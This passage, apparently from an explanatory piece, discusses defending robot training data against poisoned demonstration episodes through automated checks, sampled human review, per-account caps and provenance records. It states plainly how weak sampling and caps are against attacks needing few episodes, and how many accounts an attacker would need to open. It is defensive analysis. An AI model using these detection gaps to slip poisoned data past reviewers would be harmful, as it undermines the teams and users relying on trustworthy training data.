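Reviewers therefore have to check the contents of the recordings. A program can list every instruction, flag frozen video, and compare commands with the movement that follows. A team could also require a person to watch a sample of the recordings from each new contributor, or give those recordings less weight than trusted data until someone has watched a sample. Sampling is a weak defence if three poisoned episodes are enough for an attack. A reviewer who watches a random 10% of 23,000 episodes has about a 27% chance of seeing at least one of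 three poisoned episodes, but would almost certainly see some if 230 were poisoned.

The effectiveness of limits on contributors is also uncertain, because it depends on how many poisoned episodes an attack needs. A cap of 50 episodes per account would force an attacker who needs 230 to open five accounts, but it wouldn't affect one who needs three.

A record of who supplied each episode helps in either case, because it lets a team remove everything from a suspicious account and retrain. If a world model generates training videos, the record also has to link each video to its source image. Otherwise, the team may delete the supplier's recordings but keep training on the videos made from them.
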